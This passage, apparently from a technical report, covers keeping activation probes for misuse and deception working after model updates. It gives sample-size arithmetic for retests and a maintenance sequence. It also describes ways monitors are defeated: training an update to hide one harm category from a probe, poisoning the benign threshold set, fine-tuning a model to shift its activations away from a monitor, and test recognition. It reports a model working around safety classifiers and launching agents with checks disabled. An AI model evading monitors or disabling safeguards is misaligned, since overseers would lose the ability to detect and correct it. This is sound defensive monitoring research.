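The clearest evidence that probes are refitted for new models comes from a public competition in which Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic put safeguards like Fable 5's on Opus 4.8, keeping the same classifier but using the same data to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations. It warns that the two sets of defences are not identical because they use "model-specific probes". Cunningham and colleagues likewise used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in the live test. Wu and Wei, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that a probe "must be retrained" for each new model.

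It is unclear whether developers also refit probes after smaller updates to a released model. The main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss refitting between Gemini versions. Shire and Kim say they assume the probe stays frozen while the model changes. The large rises in false alarms they found may therefore be uncommon at developers that refit for every release. They seem more likely at a company that builds its own probe on someone else's model and doesn't control when the model changes.

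A probe can also need refitting because the rules for what to block have changed. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had blocked in Fable 5, but still blocks searches of compiled programs. Some requests that used to be positive examples are now negative ones. A frozen or realigned probe would keep applying the old rule, even if it still worked as trained.

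Safeguards can change between model releases too. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. An operator who tracks a monitor's alarm rate over time needs to record both the safeguard version and the model version.

### Why deception has few labels

A request for ransomware is harmful whichever model receives it, so Anthropic could train Opus 4.8's probe on data it already had. Developers can also generate more data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations that another classifier had labelled. Wu and Wei built datasets of up to a million examples for six safety tasks, but none was strategic deception.

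To label an answer as deceptive, reviewers need evidence of what the model represents as true and, for strategic deception, of why it said something else. An update can change both. Natural examples are also rare. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of completions showed the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off. At that rate, reviewers would have to read more than 500,000 completions to collect 50 examples, even if they recognised every one, and many of those examples might not involve deception. The monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception.

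Using the probe itself to find examples is of limited help. Suppose one completion in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 80% of these while flagging 1% of honest completions. A million completions would produce 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so reviewers would read about 126 flagged completions for each real case. They would also find only the kinds of deception that the probe already detects.

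Traffic sampled from a misuse monitor's probes also can't show which attacks the probes missed. Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it to measure how often its safeguards block legitimate searches for vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable way to estimate false alarms, but to find missed attacks, an operator needs a random sample of traffic or a detector that doesn't depend on the probe.

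Anthropic examines activations for signs of misconduct by its own models. For Mythos 5, it looked for awareness of misaligned behaviour that the model didn't put into words. Anthropic reports this work in the model's alignment assessment, separately from the safeguards that act on live traffic. The two companies' documents don't appear to describe a deception probe that blocks or escalates live responses.

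### How many examples a retest needs

Remeasuring a probe's false-alarm rate takes little work because benign prompts are easy to collect and need no new labels. If the probe meets a 1% target, an operator can expect 10 false alarms in 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.

| Target rate | Benign prompts | Expected alarms | Standard deviation | Expected alarms if the rate doubles |
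|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 200 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 20,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 20 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with a 1% target is usually enough to detect a doubling of the alarm rate. If the operator investigates whenever there are 16 or more alarms, the test will catch about 84% of doublings and trigger an unnecessary investigation about 5% of the time. A halving is harder to detect, since investigating at five or fewer alarms would catch only about 62% of halvings and be unnecessary about 7% of the time. Because a halved alarm rate often means that the probe is missing more attacks, a test of 5,000 or 10,000 prompts is worth the extra computation. A system with a target as low as 0.05% needs at least 20,000 prompts.

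The size of the benign prompt set also limits how accurately an operator can reset a threshold. If the operator resets it on 1,000 benign prompts with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

How well a probe detects deception is much harder to retest. If a probe catches 40 of 50 labelled cases of deception, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70% at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 290 cases from each version of the model. If an expert takes half an hour to label a case, every update requires about 145 hours of labelling.

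Testing the old and updated models on the same texts measures the change in a probe's detection rate more precisely. Suppose the probe detects 40 of 50 cases before the update. Afterwards it misses six of those but detects one it had missed, for a total of 35. The standard error of this 10-point drop is about 5 points, compared with almost 9 if the two models had been tested on separate sets of 50. This works for harmful prompts, but a deception test requires lies generated by the updated model, which can't be matched one to one with the old model's lies.

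Fifty transcripts can also be much less informative than 50 independent cases. If they come from five scenarios, and the probe catches either all the lies in a scenario or none of them, the standard error is closer to 18 points. A deception test therefore needs many scenarios as well as many transcripts.

### A maintenance sequence

The results on thresholds, realignment and refitting suggest the following sequence for each update.

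| Step | Evidence that triggers it | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score | Any change to the model, chat template or system message | Run stored benign and labelled harmful examples through the new version with the old probe |
| Reset | False alarms have moved, but detection is still adequate at the target rate | Choose a new threshold on the benign examples |
| Realign | Detection has fallen at the target rate, and the operator lacks the labelled data to refit | Map new activations to old ones, then reset the threshold |
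| Refit | Detection has fallen and labelled data are available, realignment has failed, or the rules have changed | Train a new probe on the new model and set its threshold |
| Withdraw | No version of the probe detects enough on fresh examples, or no valid test exists | Stop using the probe for automatic decisions and rely on text classifiers or human review |

Duan recommends retesting by default after any fine-tuning and proposes a different order of repairs: realignment, score recalibration, training a small classifier on a few labels, and finally full retraining. That order suits a fall in AUROC, but many updates mainly change the false alarm rate, and for those a reset is an easier first step.

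A reset alone can still leave a large loss of detection. In Duan's tests, the harmfulness probes' median drop in AUROC was small, but their median drop in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. The first step should therefore include labelled harmful examples as well as benign ones.

Those examples also need to cover each kind of harm separately. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and trains the model to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the false-positive rate estimate. A check on held-out harmful prompts from all three categories caught every such case, although they devised this check after seeing the results. An ordinary update might also weaken detection of one category without much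 effect on average detection across categories.

The stored benign prompts need protection too. Replacing ten prompts in a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful ones raised the reset threshold so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ten were enough because a 1% false-positive target allows only ten prompts in the set to reach the threshold.

Realignment is most useful to an operator who received a probe without its training data, or whose labels no longer apply to the new model. To be able to realign the probe, the operator should store the old activations or keep the old model until testing is finished.

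Before the update, the operator should set the minimum detection rate for keeping the probe in use. If the minimum is 75%, catching 40 of 50 cases doesn't show that the probe meets it, because the confidence interval extends down to 67%. The operator could still show the probe's scores to human reviewers as one source of evidence, but a low score would not be a good reason to skip a review.

### Refitting compared with reuse

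Refitting misuse probes at every major release is the better default. The labels usually carry over, so most of the work is running the training texts through the new model and fitting the probe. This can still take substantial compute when the inputs are long. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, adding very long prompts to the training data made training take 22 times as much compute, so they designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

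The main argument for reusing a probe is that a refitted one is a new detector with its own errors. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data, because test results varied between seeds. Refitting can therefore change which prompts a probe flags even when the model is the same. Refitting also weakens the evidence from earlier attempts to break the system, as Anthropic's warning about the Opus 4.8 competition illustrates.

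However, keeping the old weights doesn't fully preserve that evidence, because an updated model produces different activations. Reuse makes most sense for quantised copies and small updates, if the probe passes the re-scoring step.

Deciding whether to refit a probe is harder for deception than for refusal, because the available training examples of deception are mostly staged. How researchers instructed the model strongly affects what a probe learns from these examples. Refitting on them can restore the probe's test score without restoring its ability to detect real deception.

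Suppose a probe catches 90% of staged lies and 60% of real ones, and a model update lowers these rates to 60% and 40%. The operator sees only the rate for staged lies, but its drop is at least a sign that something has changed. Refitting the probe on staged lies raises that rate to 95% and leaves detection of real lies at 40%. The probe now looks better than it did before the update, although it catches a third fewer real lies.

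If the training data contrast staged lies with ordinary honest conversations, a refitted probe can separate them by detecting whether the model represents the situation as a test. This is more likely when the model recognises tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always express it in words. To keep the probe from relying on test recognition, the honest examples should come from the same scenarios as the lies and include cases in which the model was under pressure to lie but told the truth.

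Refitting also can't correct for behaviour missing from the training examples. Shire and Kim cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a model to alter its activations along the direction a monitor reads. The model could still evade monitors refitted on its unaltered activations.

An operator with 50 real cases of deception should therefore probably use them to test the probe instead of training it. Fifty labels may not be enough to train a good probe. Wu and Wei tested the all-layer design that Cunningham and colleagues use and found that, on a 72-billion-parameter base model, the probe needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance at judging truth. By their formula, 50 labels would take it about a sixth of the way from chance to its best. Simpler probes on chat models need fewer labels, but training one on all 50 cases would still leave no real cases for testing.

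The operator can instead refit the probe on staged examples that leave out some kinds of deception, then compare the frozen and refitted probes on the omitted kinds and on the real cases. If the refitted probe does better on both, it should replace the frozen one. If it does better only on the kinds of staged lies it was trained on, the operator has no evidence that refitting improved the monitor.
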